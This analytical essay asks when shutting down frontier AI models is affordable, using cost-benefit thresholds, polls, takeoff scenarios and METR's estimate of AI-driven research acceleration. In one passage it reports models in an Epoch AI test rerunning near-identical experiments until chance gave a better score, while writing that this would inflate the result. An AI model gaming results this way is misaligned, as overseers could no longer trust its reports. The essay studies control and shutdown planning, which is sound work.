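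American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules, and GDP per person is about $85,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, L is $10 million per person, not counting future generations or anything else of value. The table applies the rule to a shutdown of all frontier models.

| Cost, as a share of one year's GDP | Cost per American | Smallest risk worth acting on if the shutdown removes all of it | If it removes a tenth of it |
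|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $850 | 0.0085% | 0.085% |
| 4% | $3,400 | 0.034% | 0.34% |
| 20% | $17,000 | 0.17% | 1.7% |

Many experts give far higher probabilities than these. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by Jones, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At either probability, this rule would justify even a shutdown that cost a fifth of GDP and removed only a tenth of the danger.

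But C has to count the benefits people would give up, which may include lives saved. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI reduced mortality, society should accept relatively large risks to develop it. A shutdown may also only postpone the danger, which makes e small unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

### Jones's estimates

Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His results therefore don't estimate an acceptable shutdown cost, though they use the same value of life.

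In his model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If δ is 1%, v is 180 and η is 0.01, the answer is about 1.8% of GDP.

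In the full model, the risk falls as spending rises, with diminishing returns. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
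| One year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain quantities. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

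The larger numbers are hard to reconcile with a life valued at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so each life saved costs about $40 million. The model appears to compare the value of the lives with one year's lost consumption instead of ten. If all ten years were included, the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero, because even the first dollars spent would save lives at a cost of more than $10 million each.

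Jones's simpler calculation does not have this problem. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that comes to at least 5% of GDP a year. This holds only if the money removes the whole risk. The effect of spending on the danger matters as much as the size of the danger, and nobody has measured that effect.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similarly high figure with a different method. It compares risky AI with a future in which AI is certain to go well but society gives up part of its consumption every year, forever. Even at the low end of expert estimates of the risk, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption. This figure too is for removing the danger completely, and it assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which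 makes the future unusually valuable.

### Why the political threshold is lower, and why it moves

The pandemic gives a rough idea of the gap between the cost a society would accept in theory and the cost it bears in practice. Jones and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that society would be willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. The actual loss was about 4%. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the 28% would have bought complete escape from the virus, whereas the 4% bought only partial protection. Jones does not think the 4% was the right amount.

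Part of the reason is that the costs of prevention, as the European Environment Agency observes, are usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short term, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. If a shutdown froze bank payments, everyone would know which minister had ordered it, but nobody could prove that it had prevented a catastrophe.

Politicians may also weigh costs correctly and still refuse a shutdown because they think the danger is negligible. Under the rule, a fully effective shutdown that costs 4% of GDP is justified if the risk is 0.1% but not if it is 0.01%. Few people can tell such small probabilities apart, and no test result in 2026 could show which estimate is right.

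Economists disagree about how far governments should follow cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing much more to prevent disasters, even for people who give the distant future no special weight. Rose-Ackerman, in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, objects that it treats all costs and benefits equally, although much of the choice is about who should bear them. She recommends asking the public. Her objection matters for AI because the people who would lose most from a shutdown might not be the people AI endangers most.

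Governments sometimes give up more to stop a danger than calculations would justify. Germany replaced some of its nuclear power with coal, and the resulting air pollution may have killed more people than the nuclear closures could be expected to save. A government frightened by a vivid accident might similarly overreact by ordering a wide AI shutdown when withdrawing one model would be enough.

Governments accept more cost to stop a danger as the evidence for it grows, often in jumps. Regulators responded to the first 737 MAX crash with a notice to pilots and grounded the aircraft after a second crash five months later, although it was no more dangerous than before. They had reason to change their minds, because two similar crashes so close together were very unlikely if the design was sound. Evidence also weakens opposition, because a company can dispute a theory more easily than a pattern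 of accidents, and its allies become less willing to defend it.

The cost that governments will accept to stop a danger can rise after an accident and then fall again. Japan began restarting reactors under stricter rules while it was still paying for imported fuel and memory of the Fukushima accident had started to fade. After a frightening AI incident, a government that wants to act may have only months before the public stops accepting the cost.

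### What the polls show

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the survey, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, while 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

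CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few think AI should be stopped completely. In a later poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction and 57% said AI was bad for society. Yet half said it was good for them personally, so they would lose a benefit if it were stopped.

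This caution predates the incidents of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The two polls' wording differs too much for the drop from 72% to 64% to be evidence of a change in opinion, but the older result shows that a large majority can want restrictions for three years without getting many.

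None of these questions mentions a specific sacrifice, and people give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Pollsters could measure the political threshold better by asking people whether they would accept a shutdown if it delayed their medical appointments for six months or cost their household $3,400, and by varying the strength of the evidence of danger.

### Rivalry between states

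President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Polls on this argument are mixed. In the CBS poll, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow. They could have both only if China slowed too. But when Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025 (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

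Rivalry makes a shutdown by one country less effective. Suppose American models account for 60% of the danger, and foreign companies would replace half of them after an American shutdown. The shutdown would then remove only 30% of the danger. At a cost of 4% of GDP, the smallest risk worth acting on would rise from 0.034% to 0.11%. That threshold is still very low, so lost effectiveness alone would not stop a government that followed the rule.

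The fear of losing to a rival has a stronger effect, because a government may see defeat itself as a catastrophe. If it thinks a shutdown would remove a 1% chance of disaster from AI but add a 2% chance of losing a major war, it will keep the AI running unless it considers an AI disaster more than twice as bad as defeat. Better evidence about AI would change its mind only if it raised the estimated chance of an AI disaster.

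Governments have resisted some treaties over their economic cost and accepted others. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments of their own. The ozone treaty addressed the same worry by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out and threatening to ban products made with them. This made staying out expensive and protected companies in member countries from cheaper competitors elsewhere.

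Competition between countries can even make governments act sooner against a danger. After China and then Europe grounded the 737 MAX, the FAA looked reckless for letting it fly. The same could happen with AI if evidence showed that a model was dangerous to whoever used it, because a rival country would then gain little by keeping it. If the evidence showed only that the model was easy to misuse, a rival would have much less reason to stop using it, and its army might find the model more attractive.

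## Which comes first under slow and fast AI progress?

In a simple model with invented but plausible numbers, unambiguous evidence of AI's dangers usually arrives before dependence makes a shutdown too harmful to accept, though sometimes only months before. If AI progress is fast enough, people may lose the ability to shut AI down before either happens.

### Three clocks

The model covers a shutdown of all frontier models in one country and times three events. The dependence clock runs out when the shutdown would cost more than the government would accept even with unambiguous evidence. The evidence clock runs out when the evidence becomes unambiguous. The third clock runs out at the point of no return, which is set separately below. The other two times are:

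Years until a shutdown is unaffordable = d × log₂(T ÷ C)

Years until the evidence is unambiguous = n ÷ r

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of a shutdown today, as a share of yearly output | 0.5% |
| T | Political threshold once the evidence is unambiguous | 10% |
| d | Years for the cost to double | 1 or 2 |
| n | Independent warning signs needed | 8 |
| r | Warning signs a year | 1 or 2 |

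Nobody has measured these inputs. The 10% figure is two and a half times the largest loss in the precedents for quick action, assuming governments would give up more to stop a danger they no longer doubted. Each of the eight signs is assumed to be twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not, so together they raise a 5% belief that AI is dangerous to 93%.

The cost has to grow twentyfold to reach the threshold, which takes 4.3 doublings.

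| | Two signs a year (evidence in 4 years) | One sign a year (evidence in 8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost doubles every year (unaffordable in 4.3 years) | Evidence first, by 4 months | Dependence first, by 3.7 years |
| Cost doubles every two years (unaffordable in 8.6 years) | Evidence first, by 4.6 years | Evidence first, by 8 months |

Dependence comes first in only one of the four combinations, but where evidence leads by four months, that may be too little time to act on it. Some of the incidents of 2026 took that long to become public, and the Pentagon needed at least six months to replace Claude. If faster AI progress made dependence and evidence both grow twice as fast, evidence would lead by only two months, and ministers would still need just as long to decide.

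### Changing the inputs

| Change | Shutdown unaffordable in | Evidence unambiguous in | Combinations in which dependence comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 or 8.6 years | 4 or 8 years | 1 of 4 |
| Threshold of 20% | 5.3 or 10.6 years | 4 or 8 years | 1 of 4 |
| Threshold of 4% | 3 or 6 years | 4 or 8 years | 3 of 4 |
| Shutdown already costs 2% | 2.3 or 4.6 years | 4 or 8 years | 3 of 4 |
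| Four more signs are enough | 4.3 or 8.6 years | 2 or 4 years | None |
| Each sign is only 1.2 times as likely if AI is dangerous | 4.3 or 8.6 years | 14.5 or 29 years | 4 of 4 |

Doubling the threshold adds only one or two years, the time it takes the cost to double once more. Halving the growth rate of dependence doubles the total time available. The strength of the signs matters more than either, because a government that sees only weak signs needs 29 of them to pass 90%.

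Someone who started 2026 with a 5% belief and counted four independent signs that year is already halfway, and for that person dependence does not come first in any of the combinations. But signs count only if they concern the danger that would justify a shutdown, and the break-ins of 2026 are only weak evidence that later models will resist control.

If the cost of a shutdown doubled every year, it would grow faster than AI integration, which is rising by perhaps 10% to 50% a year. If the cost grew by 50% a year instead, the shutdown would become unaffordable in 7.4 years, and at 10% a year it would take more than 30. However, dependence can grow faster than integration if organisations dismiss the people who could do the work without AI.

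The model also assumes that the government does nothing until it is 93% sure. Suppose instead that the cost it will accept rises in proportion to its belief, so that it would accept a cost of 5% at 50% belief and 0.5% at today's 5% belief. A shutdown today costs exactly 0.5%, though that match is an accident of the chosen numbers. In the three combinations where evidence comes first, the window is open from the start and stays open for between four and nine years. In the fourth, it never opens after today, because the cost doubles every year and belief slightly less than doubles. When the cost doubles yearly and two signs appear each year, waiting for near-certainty shortens the window from more than four years to about four months.

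### If the third clock runs out early

The next table adds a point of no return, assuming that the cost doubles every year and two signs arrive each year.

| Point of no return after | Cost of a shutdown by then | Belief that AI is dangerous | Acceptable cost if the threshold rises with belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 2 years | 2% | 46% | 4.6% |
| 3 years | 4% | 77% | 7.7% |
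| 4 years | 8% | 93% | 9.3% |

If the point of no return comes after two years, a shutdown just before it would cost only 2% of output, so dependence would not be the obstacle. A government that insisted on unambiguous evidence would miss its chance because it would still be only 46% convinced, while one that weighed cost against belief would act. With one sign of danger a year, the government weighing cost against belief would be 17% convinced and would accept a loss of only 1.7% of output, so it would not act either.

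People who disagree about the future of AI disagree mainly about which of these clocks is fast.

### Slow diffusion, with time to correct mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the four steps they think every advance must pass through: researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people choose to use the products, and organisations and lawmakers then change their procedures and rules to suit. Later steps produce feedback that earlier ones need. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of training because it could practise against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took two decades to develop because engineers had to test each stage on real roads.

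Safety concerns slow adoption further. A sepsis-detection tool sold by the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Use can also be widespread but light. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI will affect society gradually even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the consequences of failing to modernise. Better technology was available, but the institutions could not adopt it. Because benefits and harms come from deployment, people have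 many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects.

Under this view, dependence in the model grows slowly and the point of no return is far off. If the cost of a shutdown doubled every four years, it would take 17 years to reach that point, and evidence would come first even if only one sign of danger appeared every two years.

Two events of 2026 count against parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased research model, so a model can harm outsiders while its maker is still developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to keep people in charge, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. But the Department of Agriculture official who called human checks untenable wanted fewer of them because his agency had lost staff, and an employer short of staff may tolerate mistakes. Narayanan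 and Kapoor accept that keeping people in control is partly a choice societies have to make. They separate their economic argument from their argument that people can control AI without solving alignment, so a reader can accept that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that it will be safe.

### Large economic effects first

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because many companies compete to build useful AI, so before anyone has a system that can transform the world, someone should already be making a lot of money from a slightly worse one.

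"Slow" progress in Christiano's sense would still be fast. Economic output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. His view therefore implies that people would see much evidence of danger, because weaker systems would misbehave in many workplaces before stronger ones did, but would also come to depend heavily on AI as the economy reorganised around it.

By a rough calculation, a government would have little time once such a boom began. Suppose AI were the whole reason output grew by 19% a year instead of 3%, and a shutdown would return output to its old path. The shutdown would then reduce output by 10% after about nine months of the boom and by 44% after four years. These figures are too high, because the factories and medicines AI had helped create would remain. Even so, the loss from a shutdown would probably reach the threshold within the first year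 or two of the boom.

In Christiano's scenario, then, the most important factor is whether the warning signs come before the growth. The misbehaviour of 2026 gives some reason for hope, since it came while AI was adding little to economic output. But at two warning signs a year, a government that saw a 5% chance that AI was dangerous when the boom began would still put it well below 50% by the time it could no longer afford a shutdown.

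### Little dependence and little warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that AI takeoff would be fast, lasting months or less. He observes that human brains differ fairly modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities and rockets. A modest improvement might similarly make an AI vastly more capable. If that AI could then redesign itself, its progress would not depend on customers buying it or firms reorganising. The last system before the dangerous one might have earned little and harmed few people, leaving little dependence on AI and little evidence of its dangers.

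Later accounts focus on software. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI finds algorithms that make it better at research, then uses that improved ability to find still better ones, all on the chips that companies already have. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, ask how much a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researcher, would speed up progress. They think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments to improve the evidence.

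Much depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, five doublings take 3.4 years, and the total never exceeds five years, however many doublings follow. If each takes 20% longer, five doublings take 7.4 years, and the tenth alone takes more than five. Many economists expect something closer to the second pattern, because researchers need chips for experiments as well as ideas, and more thinking does not produce more chips.

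In a software explosion, the third clock runs out first and the dependence clock barely matters. Shutting down the models that companies use internally for research would cost even less than the 2% in the table, because no hospital or bank relies on them. But the company that runs the models also holds most of the evidence, and a government can't act on evidence it hasn't seen.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) combines this view with a gradual start. Every company trying to win the race concentrates on automating AI research and development (R&D), and for now has little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money. Programmers therefore feel rapid change while most other workers feel very little. If the companies turned to the remaining jobs only after largely automating their research, those jobs might change all at once.

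### Dependence as the danger

In the other views, dependence matters because it makes a dangerous AI harder to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence could itself be a catastrophe, even if no AI ever seizes power or plots against anyone.

They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, so it cannot neglect its people altogether. If AI does the work better, this need disappears. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

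Competition between firms drives the change, as in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. In the model, this can raise an organisation's dependence before it has adopted any AI, because the people who could have substituted for the AI never train.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble noticing the danger. In the milder version of their scenario, output grows quickly and people stay rich through investments or state payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI outbids people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

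Each step would look like ordinary progress, so each would be a very weak warning sign. If a sign is only 1.05 times as likely when the danger is real, it takes 114 of them to raise someone's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 93%. The political threshold might also fall, since companies that profit from AI can spend money to influence politicians and public opinion. If the threshold halved every four years while the cost of a shutdown doubled every two, the cost would pass the threshold in 5.8 years, instead of 8.6 if the threshold stayed fixed.

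The argument does not show how quickly any of this would happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says its main weakness is that it includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, fought over them, organised against them and sometimes refused them, and countries have adopted them at different speeds.

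Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. The expectation of very powerful AI might similarly cause a sudden political upheaval before any such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*. In the model, the threshold would jump without any new warning sign. It could jump down as well as up, because a country that expected its rival to build very powerful AI first might become less willing to stop.

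There are signs of such a reaction. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international agreement, according to IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. But most Americans have wanted slower development for at least three years and have won few binding limits. Kulveit and colleagues expected this kind of objection and reply that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. Who is right probably depends on when the backlash comes. Strikes and boycotts work only while firms need workers and customers, so an early backlash could change the course of events, but ten years later firms might no longer need either.

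### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much AI was accelerating its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed estimate from inside a leading company. The evaluators worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined scores for unreleased models and data on computing, and interviewed about 15 staff.

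They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

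METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had already found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because companies began training models to reason at length before answering. On those measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

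The estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration could also grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this view, which changed several times during the study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

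Doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than twice as much research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If the two contributed equally at first and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
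2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the researchers' work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the increase needed today at roughly ten times.

The answer is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence. The answer also depends on the second step. If researchers' work accounted for two-thirds of the result and experiments for one-third, the range in that step would be about three to five times instead of four to nine.

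Cotra argues that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would give superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, because researchers whose work AI speeds up tenfold would soon build an AI that speeds it up more. In the model, superintelligence that soon would move the point of no return into the first row of the table. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it assumes that none of the bottlenecks METR was unsure about will matter.

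Research published in October, a few weeks before METR's report, makes that assumption look risky. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can make a research discovery alone. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked for a new way to improve a model after its initial training. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

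GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques it had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human paper, scored highest but fell short of the human method.

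The test covers one discovery, and Owen and Bye expect quick improvement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It accepts that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but finds that they cannot yet handle open-ended ones.

These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. A researcher who knows which experiment to run can save weeks by having an agent build it, even if the agent would never have thought of the experiment. While people still choose the direction and check the results, progress cannot become much faster than they can follow, and a company that lost its researchers would slow down sharply. This is a reason to put the point of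 no return later than Cotra's extrapolation suggests. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

### What outsiders could see

The acceleration was hard to detect from outside. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models ruled this out and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

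The public can check little of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help rival developers. It also withheld a few items from METR as too sensitive. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of what METR saw.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already passed the company's own early-warning threshold for accelerated research. The public learned of this in November. A delay of under four months adds about a quarter to the cost of a shutdown if that cost doubles every year, and uses up almost a third of the time left if the point of no return is a year away.

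Unlike a break-in, faster research would be just as likely if Anthropic's models were perfectly obedient, so it should not raise anyone's estimate of the chance that they are misaligned. It shortens the third clock without advancing the evidence clock.

### Can capability race ahead while diffusion stays slow?

Expert timelines differ widely, partly because they forecast different things. In a 2023 survey cited by Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The survey is old, and most of its respondents had not seen anything like today's agents, but it also asked about every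 job, while Todd's extrapolation covers only Anthropic's research.

The economist Charles Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but he expects AI to add only modestly to economic growth for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). AI research is unusually easy to speed up because the work happens on computers, tests can produce results within hours, and the people who build the tools also use them. A hospital that wants to change how it treats patients has none of these advantages.

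So far, 2026 fits this split. Anthropic's progress doubled while the share of American firms using AI rose by only about eight percentage points. High scores also did not mean that models could do an employee's job well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office and that none, including the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of its staff.

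The split is harder to reconcile with one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. If each advance needed feedback from wide use, progress inside a laboratory could not get far ahead of adoption. Unreleased models that improve at twice the old pace suggest that it can, at least on tasks that are easy to check. This does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption will stay slow. They also think recursive self-improvement cannot remove the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, because those obstacles lie outside the technology.

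Some obstacles to adopting AI lie outside the technology, such as laws, liability and the time a clinical trial takes. Others are partly technical. Firms have to reorganise their work around today's AI because it is unreliable and does not know how they do things. An AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does would require much less reorganisation, and a firm could adopt it as quickly as it could hire people.

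Early slow growth would then be a poor guide to what followed. Suppose the cost of a shutdown doubles every two years at first, reaching 1.4% of output after three years. Such an AI then goes on sale, and the cost starts doubling every three months. It would pass 10% of output in less than nine months. A government that had projected the first three years forward would have expected that to take more than five and a half years.

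## Can shutting down be made cheaper before the evidence is clear?

The cost of a shutdown depends partly on how well organisations have prepared for one. Suppose that withdrawing all frontier models would cost a country 4% of a year's output, and that preparation could cut this to 2%. Suppose also that the government would accept a loss of 10% if it were certain AI was dangerous, and proportionately less if it were less certain. Preparation would then let it act when it thought the probability of danger was 20%, instead of waiting until 40%. If two warning signs appeared each year, each twice as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it is not, the government could act eight or nine months sooner.

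If preparation cost 0.1% of output every year, the savings from a cheaper shutdown would cover that cost only if the chance of needing a shutdown were at least 5% a year. But this calculation leaves out what may be the main benefit of preparation, which is preventing harm by shutting down earlier.

### Partial steps and fallbacks

A government or a company can sometimes deal with a danger without withdrawing the whole model, by restricting who uses it, blocking one of its capabilities or cutting its computing power. Blocking a capability works best against a specific danger, such as a model that writes malicious code for anyone who asks, and works badly against a misaligned model, which could use almost any remaining capability for its own aims. Cutting computing power slows everybody's work, but it also slows the model and gives engineers time to find out what it is doing.

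| Measure | Shutdown it makes cheaper | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one capability | One model | Anthropic's filter on Fable 5, which also stopped harmless coding requests |
| Limiting who can use a model | One model | The return of Mythos 5, at first to about 100 organisations |
| Cutting computing power | One model or one company's models | Only proposed as an emergency measure |
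| Returning to an earlier model | One model | Programmers' switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 |
| Using a second supplier | One company's models | The Pentagon's replacement of Claude, which took at least six months |
| Keeping people able to do the work | All frontier models or all AI | Ten volunteers' four days without language models, and colonoscopies without AI by Polish and Norwegian doctors who had been using it |
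| Rehearsing outages | Any | Only proposed for AI |

Switching away from Fable 5 was an easy test because programmers had used it for only three days. An older model is a useful fallback only while its maker keeps it running and customers' software still works with it.

A second supplier needs spare capacity. Suppose three AI companies each serve a third of the market and use 80% of their chips. If one company's models had to be shut down, the other two could serve only 83% of total demand, even using all their chips. A contract with a second supplier would therefore be much more valuable if it reserved capacity for emergencies. TechTarget reports that some companies already add clauses resembling a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers. Such a clause may let a customer stop using a model, but the customer still needs a replacement.

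### Keeping people in practice

A hospital could rehearse an outage by having its radiologists read scans without AI one working day in twenty. This would give up about 5% of the benefit of AI and would show which tasks no one could still do without it.

An occasional drill might not preserve the radiologists' skills, however. In Lambiotte's model, with its usual values, skills fade as fast as people relearn them, so someone who practises 5% of the time would settle at about 5% of full skill. If skills faded at a quarter of that speed, the figure would be 17%, or 50% with practice one day a week. If the model is right, an occasional drill is better for testing whether a fallback works than for maintaining it.

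For the most critical tasks, a small team that never uses AI might work better. Its members would be fully skilled on the first day of a shutdown and could retrain their colleagues. If AI doubled what each person could do, keeping a tenth of the staff off it would reduce total output by 5%. A firm might not accept that loss while its rivals avoided it, so regulators may have to require such teams across a whole industry.

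### Critical infrastructure

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, transport and communications. As it replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails or to reverse course. The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing them to cyberattacks that they are still struggling to contain. It argues that the stakes are higher now because a faulty AI control system could cut off power or water.

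Pendleton and colleagues recommend following established practices for introducing risky technology when putting AI into critical infrastructure. They want governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to act before fixing problems or reversing course becomes "prohibitively costly". They think the current investment boom is strong enough to cover the extra expense of making systems resilient.

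The comparison with the 1990s supports their call to act early, since utilities are still dealing with the consequences of the connections they made then. But it doesn't establish a deadline, because utilities could still improve their security after connecting, even if it was harder. The deadline for AI may depend more on staff, since an operator can buy new equipment faster than it can train people to run a grid by hand.

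Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator needed AI to restore power after a blackout, the data centres running that AI might have no power either. The operator would need a fallback that worked without those data centres.

Governments don't yet know how large this problem is. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that there is no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. RAND Europe and Britain's AI Security Institute are developing indicators of how much operators use AI, what makes that use fragile and how well they have prepared for failures. These would come much closer to measuring dependence than adoption surveys do. Security agencies in the United States and six allied countries have published guidance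 on using AI in industrial control systems, including advice on fail-safes, according to Utility Dive.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

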